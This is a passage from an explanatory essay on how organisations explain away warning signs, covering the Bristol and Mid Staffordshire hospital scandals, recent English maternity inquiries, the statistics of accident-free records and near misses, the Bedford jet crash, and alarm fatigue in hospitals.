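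He also said the excess came mainly from two procedures, the switch in newborns and the repair of a large central hole in the heart known as an AVSD. Without those two, the register still showed a death rate 83 percent above that of other centres. The hospital records showed an excess of 44 percent, which was not statistically significant.

His most important argument was that some of his patients were sicker. Of the 15 children whose AVSDs he repaired between 1990 and 1994, 11 had other serious problems, when he would normally have expected about a quarter to. The statisticians replied that he could not look for extra risk factors only in the groups that had done badly, and that a child's condition at surgery depends partly on earlier care. Bristol carried out unusually many operations just before a child's first birthday, apparently because it had delayed them, and this pattern accounted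 for about a quarter of the excess deaths. Adjusting for how sick the children were by then would have excused the delays.

*Mortality and volume of cases in paediatric cardiac surgery*, a letter in the BMJ, attributes only 12 to 17 percent of Bristol's excess deaths to its low number of operations.

### A culture of entrapment

The organizational researchers Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe reanalysed the case in *Hospitals as Cultures of Entrapment* (2003). They argue that people who publicly commit to a course of action that is hard to reverse look for reasons why it was right, and that those reasons then shape how they read new evidence. At Bristol, the doctors had accepted the role of a specialist centre and publicly defended their results. They could explain poor results by saying that the patients were sicker or that the surgeons were still learning. Either explanation made the deaths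 look expected, so there was less reason to stop and investigate.

Bristol's death rate did not fall, as it should have if the surgeons had been on a learning curve. That defence is reasonable for a new operation, since surgeons usually improve with practice. But Wisheart had little practice, doing 15 AVSD repairs in five years, an average of three a year. At that rate his results might never have reached the national standard, and babies bore the risk in the meantime.

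The Bristol Royal Infirmary Inquiry's *Summary* describes a similar attitude among doctors, who pressed on in the hope that a new surgeon and a single site would solve the problems. It rejects lack of money as the explanation, because other centres had the same shortages. Dhasmana is a partial exception to the entrapment theory, because he went for retraining and stopped performing the switch operation on newborns, though only after several deaths.

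Entrapment helps explain why the doctors carried on, but the inquiry's emphasis on missing standards and oversight is a more convincing explanation of why nobody stopped them. There was no agreed standard for children's heart surgery. The Department of Health's advisory group on specialist centres assumed that the Royal College of Surgeons or the health authorities were monitoring quality, while the college assumed that the group or the hospital was.

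Norman Halliday, the group's medical secretary, said he could not pursue the Welsh complaint of 1986 because it came without evidence. In 1992 he received figures showing a death rate of about 30 percent among babies, but he did not act on them, and later said nobody had told him they indicated a problem.

Terence English, a member of the group and president of the Royal College of Surgeons, came closer to acting. In July 1992 he reread a report he had just endorsed and saw that Bristol had the worst results of any centre. He told Halliday about his reservations, but the two later disagreed about whether he had mentioned the deaths, and the group never learned why he had reservations. The group decided to end the special status of every centre, and Bristol's surgeons went on operating.

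Normalization of deviance fits Bristol only in part. The doctors had no formal limit to depart from, but they treated the national average as an informal standard, citing it when they thought it supported them. Their own annual reports showed the unit's death rate at about twice that average by 1989, and Wisheart attributed the gap to a few complex procedures. Vaughan describes this kind of reinterpretation. But Bristol did not have the run of harmless departures that she also describes. The harm was visible all along, but the doctors could treat each death as one of the losses they expected from risky surgery.

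### Monitoring since Bristol

The General Medical Council disciplined three doctors, including Roylance, according to The Independent's *Bristol heart inquiry*. The public inquiry made 198 recommendations, among them agreed standards of care, published results and independent monitoring of hospitals.

Children's intensive care units now have the kind of monitoring that Bristol lacked. Under a system called PICANet, each unit runs a sequential test on its own deaths, and a central team watches the results and alerts units that look unusual. Spiegelhalter thinks this outside check is essential because units are capable of "considerable self-deception" about emerging problems. For children's heart surgery, a national institute publishes charts that compare death rates, allowing for each centre's size, according to REF's *Methods for Comparing Clinical Outcomes across Institutions*. In 2010 an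 inquiry into deaths at a children's heart unit in Oxford led to the end of surgery there.

Monitoring can also lapse. In 2007 Spiegelhalter helped set up a tool for England's health regulator that searched thousands of death rates for unusual results. The regulator paused it at the start of the Covid pandemic, and as of January 2024 he understood that it had not restarted. England still publishes a single death ratio for each hospital, a cruder measure of the kind that prompted concern about Mid Staffordshire.

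## Mid Staffordshire: a mortality alarm explained away

In April 2007 a published guide to English hospitals showed that Mid Staffordshire, a small hospital trust in the Midlands, had one of the highest death rates in the country. Bristol's doctors had waited about 18 months for national figures, but this comparison was public and named the trust. The trust's managers thought the most likely explanation was poor record-keeping. They were right that the records were poor, but the care was also poor.

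The Healthcare Commission's *Investigation into Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust* (2009) is the most detailed account of the hospital itself. The Commission, which then regulated English health care, interviewed more than 300 people. Robert Francis, a barrister, later chaired two inquiries. According to XpertHR's *Mid Staffordshire public inquiry*, he found in 2010 that the trust had given many patients unacceptable care over a sustained period. For his 2013 report, he heard more than 250 witnesses and examined why outside bodies had not stepped in.

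### Care at Stafford Hospital

The trust's main hospital, in Stafford, had about 350 beds. In its accident and emergency department (A&E), receptionists with no clinical training assessed new arrivals from a desk where they could not see the waiting room. In May 2008 the department had one consultant but needed at least three. Many patients went next to the emergency assessment unit, where nurses had no training in reading the heart monitors, which were sometimes off.

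Families said that on the medical wards call bells went unanswered, medicines were missed and patients were left for hours in soiled sheets. Of the 103 patients and relatives who contacted the Commission, 99 were critical. People with bad experiences are more likely to come forward, but the trust also ranked in the worst fifth on 39 of 62 questions in a 2007 national survey of inpatients.

The government required A&E departments to see and move every patient within four hours. Managers sometimes asked doctors to leave seriously ill patients and treat minor cases that were about to exceed the limit. Staff also moved patients to a side unit to "stop the clock", although the unit had no nurses of its own.

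### Saving £10 million

The trust wanted to become a foundation trust, which would free it from central government control and let it keep any surplus. In 2006/07 it set out to save £10 million, about 8 percent of its turnover, and cut more than 150 posts. A regulator had warned in 2002 that the trust had few nurses for a hospital of its kind. In the year to April 2007 it lost the equivalent of nearly 130 full-time nurses. It was also closing beds, but nursing staff per bed still fell by about 17 percent between March 2006 and March 2008.

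Some of this pressure came from within the trust. The regional health authority said that its predecessor had asked for savings of 3.5 percent of turnover, or about £4.4 million, and that anything more was the trust's own decision. The authority had an interest in saying so, but the £10 million target included a planned surplus of £1 million. The board said its top priority was patient safety, but the Commission concluded that it was foundation status.

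The trust ended 2006/07 with a surplus and did not use it to replace the nurses. An independent review in late 2007 found it 120 posts short. The board approved £1.7 million for more nursing staff in March 2008, when it already knew that the Commission would investigate. Someone at that meeting asked whether the cuts had been a mistake and was told that the shortage was a historic problem and the savings had not made much difference. The shortage was old, but losing another 130 nurses almost certainly made it worse.

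### Complaints and incident reports

In 2005 the trust had almost three times the typical rate of complaints about nursing. That year it closed the committee where a board member had reviewed individual complaints. From then on, the board's outside directors saw only summaries, in categories such as "communication" and "quality of care".

The annual report for 2006/07 showed complaints falling by 7 percent, which hid a rise among inpatients from 187 to 218 because complaints from outpatients fell by more. In March 2007 a senior committee learned that formal complaints had jumped from 14 in January to 40 in February, mostly about basic nursing. According to the minutes, the committee discussed only how quickly the trust was answering them.

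The hospital also missed warnings in staff reports. Between April 2005 and August 2008, staff on three medical wards filed 515 incident reports, 191 of them about staffing. In July 2007, one committee received incident reports that mentioned omitted treatment and complications of surgery. That month, a more senior committee received the same incidents under headings like "admission, transfer and discharge". This is structural secrecy inside a single organization. NASA's briefing on the O-rings had similarly lost its reference to temperature as it moved up the hierarchy.

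### How an HSMR works

The figure in the 2007 guide was a hospital standardized mortality ratio (HSMR), a measure developed by the Dr Foster Research Unit at Imperial College London. It covers the diagnoses responsible for 80 percent of hospital deaths. A statistical model uses national records to estimate each patient's risk of dying, given their main diagnosis, age, sex, other illnesses, level of deprivation and whether they came in as an emergency. The sum of those risks is the expected number of deaths. The HSMR is the observed number of deaths divided by the expected number, times 100, so 100 is average.

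Here is an invented hospital with only three kinds of patient:

| Patients | Number | National death rate | Expected deaths | Observed deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, over 75 | 200 | 25% | 50 | 62 |
| Heart failure, 60 to 75 | 300 | 10% | 30 | 38 |
| Broken hip | 500 | 4% | 20 | 27 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | | **100** | **127** |

Its HSMR is 127. Now suppose that 100 of the pneumonia patients also had kidney failure, which nobody recorded, and that 40 percent of such patients die nationally. Recording it would add 15 expected deaths and lower the HSMR to 110, even though the same 127 people had died. Coding, the work of turning doctors' notes into standard categories, can therefore make a hospital look much better or worse than it is.

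Mid Staffordshire's hospital standardised mortality ratio (HSMR) was 127 for 2005/06 and 125 for 2003 to 2006, the fourth highest in England. The Commission calculated a separate ratio for adults admitted as emergencies, which ranged from 127 to 145 over the three years from April 2005. It found no excess mortality among patients admitted for planned treatment.

### The coding explanation

The trust had good reason to suspect its coding. In early 2007 a firm it had hired found that its records left out many patients' other illnesses, an omission that inflates an HSMR. A later audit found that only 72 percent of main diagnoses and 60 percent of secondary ones were coded correctly, which put the trust in the worst quarter nationally.

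The Commission had several reasons to doubt that coding explained everything. Crude death rates, which ignore diagnoses, were also high, though that could have been because the patients were older or sicker. The excess also appeared in many unrelated conditions, and it remained when the Commission counted deaths within 30 days of admission, including those after discharge. The audit found that correcting the codes would have moved 7 percent of cases into a different payment group, compared with 9.4 percent nationally. But the audit covered only four specialties and did not include the general medical wards, which weakens this evidence.

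In August 2007 the trust set up a group of its own consultants to read the notes of some patients who had died. For one two-week period that October, the group judged 34 of 35 deaths "predictable". The Commission's advisers reread eight of the files, including seven deaths the group had judged predictable. They agreed with the group about two, and found substandard care in all eight. One file contained a complaint that the patient had spent four hours in a soiled bed, but the group had recorded no "care issues" in that case.

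The group had no written criteria, and "predictable" was a poor test. A very sick patient's death can be predictable even when the care is bad. A death also becomes more predictable once staff have missed several days of warning signs.

*Data blindness* (Whitfield, 2009) describes the trust as "bogged down in disputes about coding" while patients' complaints went unheeded. BP's staff did something similar at Macondo when they attributed an odd pressure reading to a broken gauge. In each case the explanation was possible, and people chose it over one that would have required them to change their plans.

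### What the outside bodies knew

Several bodies outside the trust could have intervened, but each took reassurance from another:

- **The primary care trust**, which paid for local patients' treatment, said it had no sign of poor care before the investigation. It relied on the Commission's ratings and on the scrutiny that came with the foundation application. Its chief executive asked family doctors about the hospital and heard only about late letters. When the organization asked local doctors' groups again, after a campaign by relatives, the answers were "highly critical".
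- **The strategic health authority**, which oversaw the region, knew mainly about the trust's finances. After the HSMR came out, it commissioned researchers at the University of Birmingham to find out whether coding was to blame. It accepted the trust's account of its own inquiries and concentrated on other hospitals.
- **The Healthcare Commission** learned of the first of 11 specific mortality alerts in July 2007. Its ratings staff meanwhile worked largely from the trust's own assessment. In October 2008 the Commission rated the trust's quality of services "good", five months after its investigators had demanded urgent changes in A&E.

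Patient Safety Learning's *Report of the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry* (2013) adds that the Department of Health had also scrutinized the foundation bid. A bid needed a health minister's support before it went to Monitor, the regulator of foundation trusts. The minister would have depended on advice from the department and the health authority, and the health authority could say little about the quality of care. The HSMR was public from April 2007, but the alerts were not.

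Monitor approved the bid on 1 February 2008. The Commission was still waiting for the trust to answer a letter it had sent the previous October about deaths among patients with aneurysms. Francis criticized the two regulators for failing to share what they knew. In March 2009, Monitor installed an interim chair and ordered the appointment of an interim chief executive.

Two of these bodies were formed by mergers in 2006 and received no proper handover. That helps explain why they knew so little, but not why they treated one another's approval as evidence. ITV's *Key recommendations of NHS Mid Staffordshire public inquiry* (2013) reports that Francis criticized the board and the local health authorities without blaming any single person or organization.

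### 400 to 1,200 deaths

*Shocking NHS trust condemned*, a March 2009 summary by the law firm Irwin Mitchell, says that between 400 and 1,200 more people died at the trust over three years than expected. The range came from a draft of the Commission's report. The Commission removed it before publication, but it reached the press and people kept repeating it. Even *First, do no harm* (2013), by the fact-checking charity Full Fact, refers to failings that "resulted in up to 1200 deaths".

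Such numbers can be calculated from the mortality ratio. A trust with 900 deaths a year and a ratio of 127 has about 190 excess deaths a year, or 570 over three years. With a ratio of 145, it has about 840 over three years. But chance, unrecorded illness and a local shortage of hospice beds can inflate these estimates. After taking advice from independent statisticians, Francis concluded in his 2010 report that it would be unsafe to infer any number of avoidable deaths, or even a range.

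Critics of the HSMR argue that it cannot measure avoidable deaths. The Birmingham researchers wrote in the *BMJ* in 2009 that the model's adjustments were unreliable because hospitals differed in how thoroughly they coded. In 2015 Helen Hogan and colleagues published a review of 3,400 deaths at 34 English trusts. They judged 3.6 percent of the deaths probably avoidable and found no significant link between a trust's share of avoidable deaths and its HSMR.

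If about 4 in every 100 deaths are avoidable, a hospital with twice the usual number of avoidable deaths would have an HSMR of only 104, which nobody would notice. For bad care alone to produce an HSMR of 127, the hospital would need nearly eight times the usual number. Reviewers do miss avoidable deaths when the notes are poor, as Stafford's were, but some of the excess there probably still had causes other than bad care.

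The trust's later figures also support the critics. Between July and September 2008, its HSMR for emergency patients was 79.7, much better than average, but the crude death rate among the patients it covers was 7.8 percent, almost the same as the 7.6 percent in those months of 2005. Summer figures tend to be low, but that can't account for the whole drop from an annual figure of 127. Better coding or a different mix of patients probably explains much of it.

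The critics are right that nobody should use an HSMR to count victims, but that doesn't excuse the trust. The Commission called the statistics a trigger for its investigation, not an explanation. Its procedure allowed for false alarms by first asking a hospital for more information, which was often enough to close the case. Mid Staffordshire sent answers with too little detail, or none. Looking at the wards would also have taken little effort, since the state of A&E was obvious to the inspectors who visited. According to Patient Safety Learning, the truth came out partly through the mortality rates but mainly through persistent complaints from patients and their families. An uncertain alarm and many complaints about the same hospital are much stronger evidence together than either is alone.

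### Adapted or silenced

Many clinical staff had not come to think of the care as normal. In a 2006 survey, only 27 percent of staff said they would be happy to be patients at the trust, compared with 42 percent nationally. Most of the doctors the Healthcare Commission interviewed would not have wanted a relative treated there. Staff also filed 191 reports about staffing problems.

There was some intimidation. Nurses told the Commission they had been afraid to criticize a reorganization of the wards, and managers ignored those who did, until the nurses were too demoralized to protest. The official patients' forum expelled a member who, in 2006, gave a newspaper the number of *Clostridium difficile* infections, taken from minutes that nobody had marked confidential.

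But most of the staff had a reporting system and used it, so "silenced" is a little too strong for them. Their problem was mainly that they got no response. In the 2007 staff survey, the trust was in the worst fifth both for how many staff had witnessed errors and for whether reporting them led to action.

People further from the bedside had become more used to poor care. Most non-clinical staff thought the care was good. The consultants who reviewed deaths read about neglect and saw nothing to record. Managers listed problems such as those with the heart monitors on the risk register and left them there from one year to the next. Between April 2004 and May 2008, the trust never filled all the nursing posts in its own budget, a clear case of a group accepting a departure from its own standard.

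Vaughan's term therefore fits the managers and reviewers better than the nurses. The departures harmed patients, as they did at Bristol, but many patients at Mid Staffordshire were old and very ill, so their deaths seldom seemed to need explaining.

### The maternity inquiries

English inquiries have repeatedly found hospitals dismissing deaths in maternity units, where a death ought to be harder to dismiss because most mothers and babies are healthy. In 2022 Donna Ockenden, a midwife, reported that better care might have saved 201 babies at Shrewsbury and Telford. Later that year Bill Kirkup, a doctor, concluded the same about 45 of the 65 baby deaths he examined in East Kent. He also called for national monitoring that could distinguish a failing unit from random variation in small numbers.

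Ockenden's report on Nottingham's maternity services came out on 24 June 2026. The review covered more than 2,500 cases from 2012 to 2025 and was the largest of its kind in the health service, according to Bond Turner's *Ockenden’s Final Report Into Maternity Services At Nottingham University Hospitals NHS Trust* (2026). LBC's *Pregnant women 'ignored' before they lost babies, maternity review finds* reports that more than 500 mothers and babies died or suffered avoidable harm. Cooper's *Ockenden Review Into Nottingham Maternity Services Published* traces the warning signs back to 2007 and notes that outside reviews in 2015 and 2016 found the same problems continuing.

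Nottingham's staff seem to have been used to the danger and afraid to speak up. *Ockenden report reveals devastating maternity failures* (Barnes, 2026) quotes a finding of "normalising of abnormal findings", which is very close to Vaughan's idea, and also describes fear and bullying. Ockenden wrote to the health secretary that mothers and staff had reported bullying by "a small minority of powerful leaders".

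A national investigation of 12 trusts, led by Baroness Valerie Amos, reported six days later. Several mothers told investigators that staff had dismissed serious harm as "just one of those things", which is much like calling it "predictable". According to Mondaq's *Amos Report*, Amos found that boards were not "sufficiently curious" and that staff feared blame. Kirkup had worked on the investigation but resigned before the report came out. Harris writes in *Will The Amos Report Or The Ockenden Report Have More Impact* that Kirkup wanted more open criticism of the "normal birth ideology" he believed some units still held.

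Ministers accepted Amos's recommendations and promised a national maternity commissioner. *Not Heard, Dismissed, Ignored* (Duprey, 2026) lists an extra £41 million for safety and a national action plan due in December 2026. Bereaved families say the investigation was not independent enough and want a statutory public inquiry. Amos's team counted 895 recommendations on maternity care between 2014 and 2025, so the problem is not a shortage of advice. The commissioner will be useful mainly if the job includes checking whether hospitals have carried out the recommendations of earlier inquiries.

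## What a long run without an accident can show

NASA and AECL, the maker of the Therac-25, each defended a dangerous machine by pointing to its record. Such an argument can be reasonable, because a machine that has worked 100,000 times is usually more likely to work again than one that has worked ten times, and no airline or hospital could run without relying on experience. But people tend to claim far more from a clean record than it can support, and they often count trials that have little to do with the next one.

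### The rule of three

Suppose a machine has the same probability of failing, *p*, every time it runs, and that the trials are independent, so that one result doesn't affect the next. The chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A long clean run would be unlikely if *p* were high, so it counts as evidence against high values. Statisticians often rule out any value that would have given the run less than a 5 percent chance. The highest value left is the 95 percent upper bound:

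1. Set the chance of the clean run to 5 percent: (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.
2. Take natural logarithms: *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3.
3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. So *n* × *p* is about 3, and *p* is about 3/*n*.

By the "rule of three", if a complication has not occurred in n operations, the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons for runs of more than 30 patients. After 60 operations without a particular complication, its true rate could still be as high as 5 percent, even though the surgeon may feel that it never happens.

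| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 24 (shuttle flights before Challenger's last) | 11.7%, or about 1 in 9 |
| 87 (shuttle flights between the Challenger and Columbia accidents) | 3.4%, or about 1 in 30 |
| 100,000 | 0.003%, or about 1 in 33,000 |

The figure for 24 flights comes from the exact formula, because the shortcut is slightly off for so short a run. It doesn't mean the shuttle was that dangerous, since NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about one in 67. But Feynman reported that some NASA managers put the risk at one in 100,000. NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss for the flight record alone to support that figure.

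Even 100,000 successes without a failure can't rule out, at 95% confidence, a failure rate of about one in 33,000. The world's airlines make roughly 100,000 flights a day, so that rate would mean about three crashes every day.

People can misuse the upper bound, though, by treating it as a best estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several bounds compounds their pessimism. If a valve and an alarm have each worked 100 times without failing, the rule gives each an upper bound of 3 percent on its failure rate. Multiplying the two gives 0.09 percent for both failing together, but that assumes the worst about both devices at once.

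*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* makes a similar objection and concludes that it is "better to be candid than conservative". It recommends Bayesian analysis, which starts from what people already know about a risk and updates it with each new result. Bayesian analysis can also use what happened during the trials that did not fail.

### How a near miss should change the estimate

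Take an invented rocket joint that is either sound or flawed. Engineers think there is a 10 percent chance that it is flawed, and they expect these results from each flight:

| Result | If the joint is sound | If the joint is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| No damage | 98.9% | 70% |
| Damage, but the rocket survives | 1% | 25% |
| The rocket is lost | 0.1% | 5% |

Before the first flight, there is an estimated 10 percent chance that the rocket's joint is flawed. The risk of losing the rocket is 5 percent if the joint is flawed and 0.1 percent if it is sound, so the overall risk is about 0.6 percent. The rocket then comes back with nobody hurt but with a damaged joint. Damage is 25 times as likely from a flawed joint as from a sound one, so the probability that the joint is flawed rises to about 74 percent. The estimated risk on the next flight is therefore 3.7 percent, about six times the first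 estimate.

If the engineers record only that the rocket survived, the estimated risk falls very slightly, because a rocket with a sound joint would survive 99.9 percent of the time and one with a flawed joint 95 percent of the time. If they also record the damage, the same flight makes the rocket look much more dangerous, and it would take about ten undamaged flights in a row to bring the estimate back to where it started.

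Stephanie Barr of the Aerospace Corporation argued in a NASA conference paper that a spacecraft program with many near misses can look more reliable on a pass/fail record than a healthy program with one unusual failure. *NASA Revisits Space Shuttle Close Calls* (Halvorson, 2005) reports near-catastrophic problems on at least one shuttle mission in ten. That would be 11 or more missions by 2005, compared with two losses.

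NASA's managers could reasonably reply that each time a damaged O-ring held, they learned that damage was not always fatal. But only 14 flights had come back with damaged rings, far fewer than the shuttle's full record. Fourteen safe returns are still consistent with a risk of up to 19 percent that the next damaged ring will destroy the shuttle, and by then NASA was finding damage on most flights.

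### When past trials don't count

The rule of three assumes that the next trial is like the earlier ones. The joints at Challenger's last launch were 22°F colder than at any earlier launch. Only four flights had launched at 63°F or below, and all four survived, which is consistent with a failure rate as high as 53 percent. NASA had no trials near freezing, so its flight record could not put the upper limit on the failure rate at those temperatures below 100 percent.

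A clean record can also be due to a safeguard that nobody is thinking about. The Therac-20's hardware interlocks hid a software fault that killed people once AECL left the interlocks out of the Therac-25. Lion Air flight 043 landed safely, perhaps because a third pilot was in the cockpit, and the aircraft crashed on its next flight, when the crew had no such help. Neither clean record gave much evidence of how the system would behave without the safeguard.

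A backup gives less protection when the same cause can disable both it and the main part. Suppose a sensor fails once in 1,000 flights and an aircraft carries two. If the failures are independent, both sensors will fail on one flight in a million. But if just 5 percent of failures come from something that hits both sensors, such as ice, the aircraft will lose both about once in 20,000 flights, roughly 50 times as often. A record of single failures would not show this difference. Cold posed the same threat to the shuttle's backup O-rings because it stiffened both rings in a joint.

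Shared causes also reduce the number of independent trials. A hundred machines running the same program under the same easy conditions amount to fewer than 100 separate tests. If the program has a fault that only fast typing can trigger, every machine has the fault, but none will show it until someone types fast enough.

### How people judge near misses

*How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) tested whether people treat lucky escapes as successes. Students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rated a fictional manager of an unmanned spacecraft project who was short of time and skipped an investigation of a possible design flaw. Some participants read that the mission succeeded, and others that it failed. A third group read about a near miss, in which the flaw caused trouble but the spacecraft survived because the sun happened to be in a helpful position.

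Participants rated the lucky manager about the same as the successful one, and rated both significantly differently from the manager whose mission had failed. The NASA group did no better than the students, which is worrying because the agency had lost two shuttles after a series of near misses.

In a second set of studies, people who knew about earlier near misses chose a riskier option than people who did not. They felt the risk was lower, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. So a manager can state the correct probability and still act as if it were lower. This also makes it harder to argue that the participants had drawn a sound statistical inference from the near misses.

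Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) found a similar effect with hurricanes. People who had information about near misses were less likely to buy flood insurance. In the first study, according to ASIS International's *Prior near misses make people overconfident in emergency situations* (2011), about 100 participants, including MBA students, imagined that they had just bought a house in a hurricane-prone area. One group heard nothing about near misses, another heard about one the year before, and a third heard about several seasons of them. With about 33 people in each group, two groups would have to differ by more than 20 percentage points to give a statistically clear result, so the study could detect a large effect but not measure it precisely.

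Near misses can make people more cautious as well as more complacent. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, count an escape as a near miss only if it came from luck rather than skill. They tested people with varying real experience of such hazards in three settings: evacuating a house before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and running an oil rig with a storm approaching. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen underestimated the danger next time and took more risk, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions.

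Dillon, in *Close encounters*, distinguishes "resilient" from "vulnerable" near misses. She also describes a field study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of two hurricanes in the summer of 1996. Hurricane Bertha threatened South Carolina but hit North Carolina instead, and Hurricane Fran followed later that summer. Dow and Cutter looked for a "cry wolf" effect, in which the first warning would have made people complacent about Fran, and did not find one. People who have just packed their cars and left home may remember the danger better than people who read a paragraph about it.

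Airlines seem to respond to the same distinction. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley analysed data on American airlines from 1990 to 2007 in *Airline Safety Improvement through Experience with Near-Misses*. Airlines improved after accidents and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after incidents with no clear warning of serious harm. This is stronger evidence than the laboratory studies because the airlines were making real decisions, though it can't show what anyone was thinking.

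Dillon and Tinsley worked on all of these near-miss studies except Dow and Cutter's, so more studies by other researchers would be useful. Independent evidence does support the broader tendency behind them, outcome bias, which means judging a decision by how it turned out. The original experiment, by Jonathan Baron and John Hershey in 1988, had only 20 participants, who judged medical decisions that differed only in their results. FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, an entry in a database of replications, records a successful replication in 2023. FORRT's *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* records another, in which NBA basketball coaches changed their starting line-up more often after a narrow loss than after a narrow win, even though a point or two either way is mostly luck.

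The bias does not appear everywhere. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* failed to confirm that chance outcomes affect people's judgments of how ethical a decision was. There is better evidence that experts judge competence by results, which is more relevant to safety. PsyPost's *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* describes a study in which 142 pilots read about flights into doubtful weather that began identically and ended in a safe landing, a close call or a crash. The concern, as the title suggests, is that pilots learn the wrong lesson from a close call.

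People who raise an alarm can also be judged by how things turn out. *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism* (Brazel, Maksymov and Schaefer, 2019) found that evaluators rewarded audit staff who asked sceptical questions and uncovered an error in the accounts, but penalized those who asked equally justified questions and found no error. An attempt in the same study to reduce this effect failed. Most justified checks find nothing, so an employer that judges them by results will gradually teach its staff to stop checking.

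### The falling count of shuttle anomalies

People who come to see lucky escapes as successes may eventually stop reporting them. In 2013 Dillon, Rogers, Madsen and Tinsley looked for this in the shuttle program by counting the anomalies that NASA reported on each mission before and after the two accidents. According to a summary by Sedlar and colleagues, NASA reported far more anomalies on the early missions than on the later ones that led up to each disaster. The researchers think people had got used to the anomalies rather than fixed them.

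The number of reported problems can fall because engineers fix things, or because crews and engineers look for trouble less carefully once a spacecraft is familiar. But before Challenger, damage to the O-rings became much more common while the total number of reports fell. NASA originally classed the loss of foam from the fuel tank as an in-flight anomaly, then downgraded it to an "action item" a few months before the Columbia accident.

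Foam also came off often enough to seem ordinary. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that this may have happened on every mission. Foam came off the left bipod ramp, a wedge near the front of the tank, on about 10 percent of the flights for which there was visible evidence. Vaughan adds that the shuttle had anomalies in many parts on every mission, because it was still experimental even though NASA treated it as operational. An engineer who receives dozens of anomaly reports after each flight can't treat every one as a sign of disaster.

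The number of near misses an organization records also depends on its leaders. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study of anomalies on unmanned NASA missions from 1989 to 2010. People recognized more near misses when leaders stressed the project's importance and put safety ahead of goals such as efficiency. A low count can therefore mean that the machine is safe or that people have stopped looking, so a manager needs other evidence before treating it as good news.

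### The Bedford crash and 143,756 other flights

On 31 May 2014 a Gulfstream G-IV business jet ran off the end of a runway at Bedford, Massachusetts, and caught fire, killing all seven people aboard. The pilots had tried to take off with the gust lock on, which holds the control surfaces still to prevent wind damage while the aircraft is parked. They should have moved the controls through their full range before takeoff, a check that takes a few seconds and would have revealed the problem.

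In its 2015 report, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used data from the jet's recorder to show that the same two pilots had failed to make a complete check before 98 percent of their previous 175 takeoffs. This fits the basic definition of normalization of deviance well, on the scale of a two-person crew. The pilots ignored a written standard almost every time, and nothing bad happened.

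The pilots' long run of safe flights showed that they nearly always remembered to release the lock. It didn't show that the check was unnecessary, because a missed check does no harm unless the lock is on. The check was there for the one time they forgot. Gulfstream had also provided an interlock to stop pilots from setting takeoff power with the lock on, but the NTSB found that it did not restrict the throttle as intended.

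The board wanted to know whether other crews did the same. In 2016 the National Business Aviation Association published an analysis of 143,756 flights by 379 business aircraft between 2013 and 2015. Pilots had made only a partial check before 15.6 percent of takeoffs and no check before 2 percent, a total of about 25,000 takeoffs without a complete check.

A rough calculation shows how this affects accident prediction. Suppose pilots make a million takeoffs and skip or shorten the check on 18 percent of them. They leave the lock on once in 100,000 takeoffs, whether or not they complete the check. A complete check catches the mistake 99 percent of the time, an incomplete one never does, and a takeoff with the lock on always ends in a crash.

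| | Complete check | Incomplete check |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoffs | 820,000 | 180,000 |
| Takeoffs begun with the lock on | 8.2 | 1.8 |
| Expected crashes | 0.08 | 1.8 |

In this example, about 96 percent of crashes follow an incomplete check, but only one incomplete check in 100,000 leads to a crash. Investigators will therefore find an incomplete check before nearly every crash, even though an inspector who notices crews skipping parts of the check will almost never see a crash result.

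So a single deviation is a very poor predictor of disaster, even when it makes disaster 100 times more likely. An incomplete check on one flight would barely have distinguished the Bedford pilots from other crews, who did the same on more than one flight in six. A habit is much more informative, because a crew that skipped checks at the average rate would have essentially no chance of doing so on 98 percent of 175 takeoffs, as the Bedford pilots did. Their employer could have found this pattern in the recorder data before the crash.

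### Workarounds, alarms and overrides in hospitals

Hospital staff deviate from procedure even more often than pilots do, often because the equipment leaves them little choice. Many hospitals ask nurses to scan the bar codes on the patient's wristband and the drug before giving it. A 2008 study of these systems at five hospitals, by Ross Koppel and colleagues, identified 15 kinds of workaround and 31 causes, including torn labels, dead batteries and wristbands that patients had chewed or soaked. Some nurses kept spare copies of patients' bar codes on carts or doorframes and scanned those instead. Nurses overrode the system's alerts for 10.3 percent of the medications they charted.

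Almost all of those doses must have been harmless, or patients would have died in large numbers. But scanning does reduce errors. In a 2010 study of about 14,000 doses at a Boston hospital, Eric Poon and colleagues found errors other than bad timing in 11.5 percent of doses given without bar-code scanning and 6.8 percent of those given with it. A nurse who bypasses the scanner gives up that protection each time but will hardly ever see a consequence.

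Alarms are harder to judge, because the staff who ignore them are usually right. Barbara Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm from the patient monitors in five intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days in 2013. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms, of which 187 per bed per day were audible. The team checked 12,671 arrhythmia alarms and found that 89 percent were false.

Silencing heart rhythm alarms is unsafe even though only 11 percent of them are real. The chance that one is real is still thousands of times higher than the chance that a missed flight-control check will end in a crash. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, received reports of 98 alarm-related incidents between January 2009 and June 2012, and 80 of those patients died. Hospitals report such incidents voluntarily, so the real number was probably higher. Nurses hear an alarm every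 few minutes, so telling them to be more vigilant is unlikely to help much. Removing false alarms would give them more reason to respond to those that remain.

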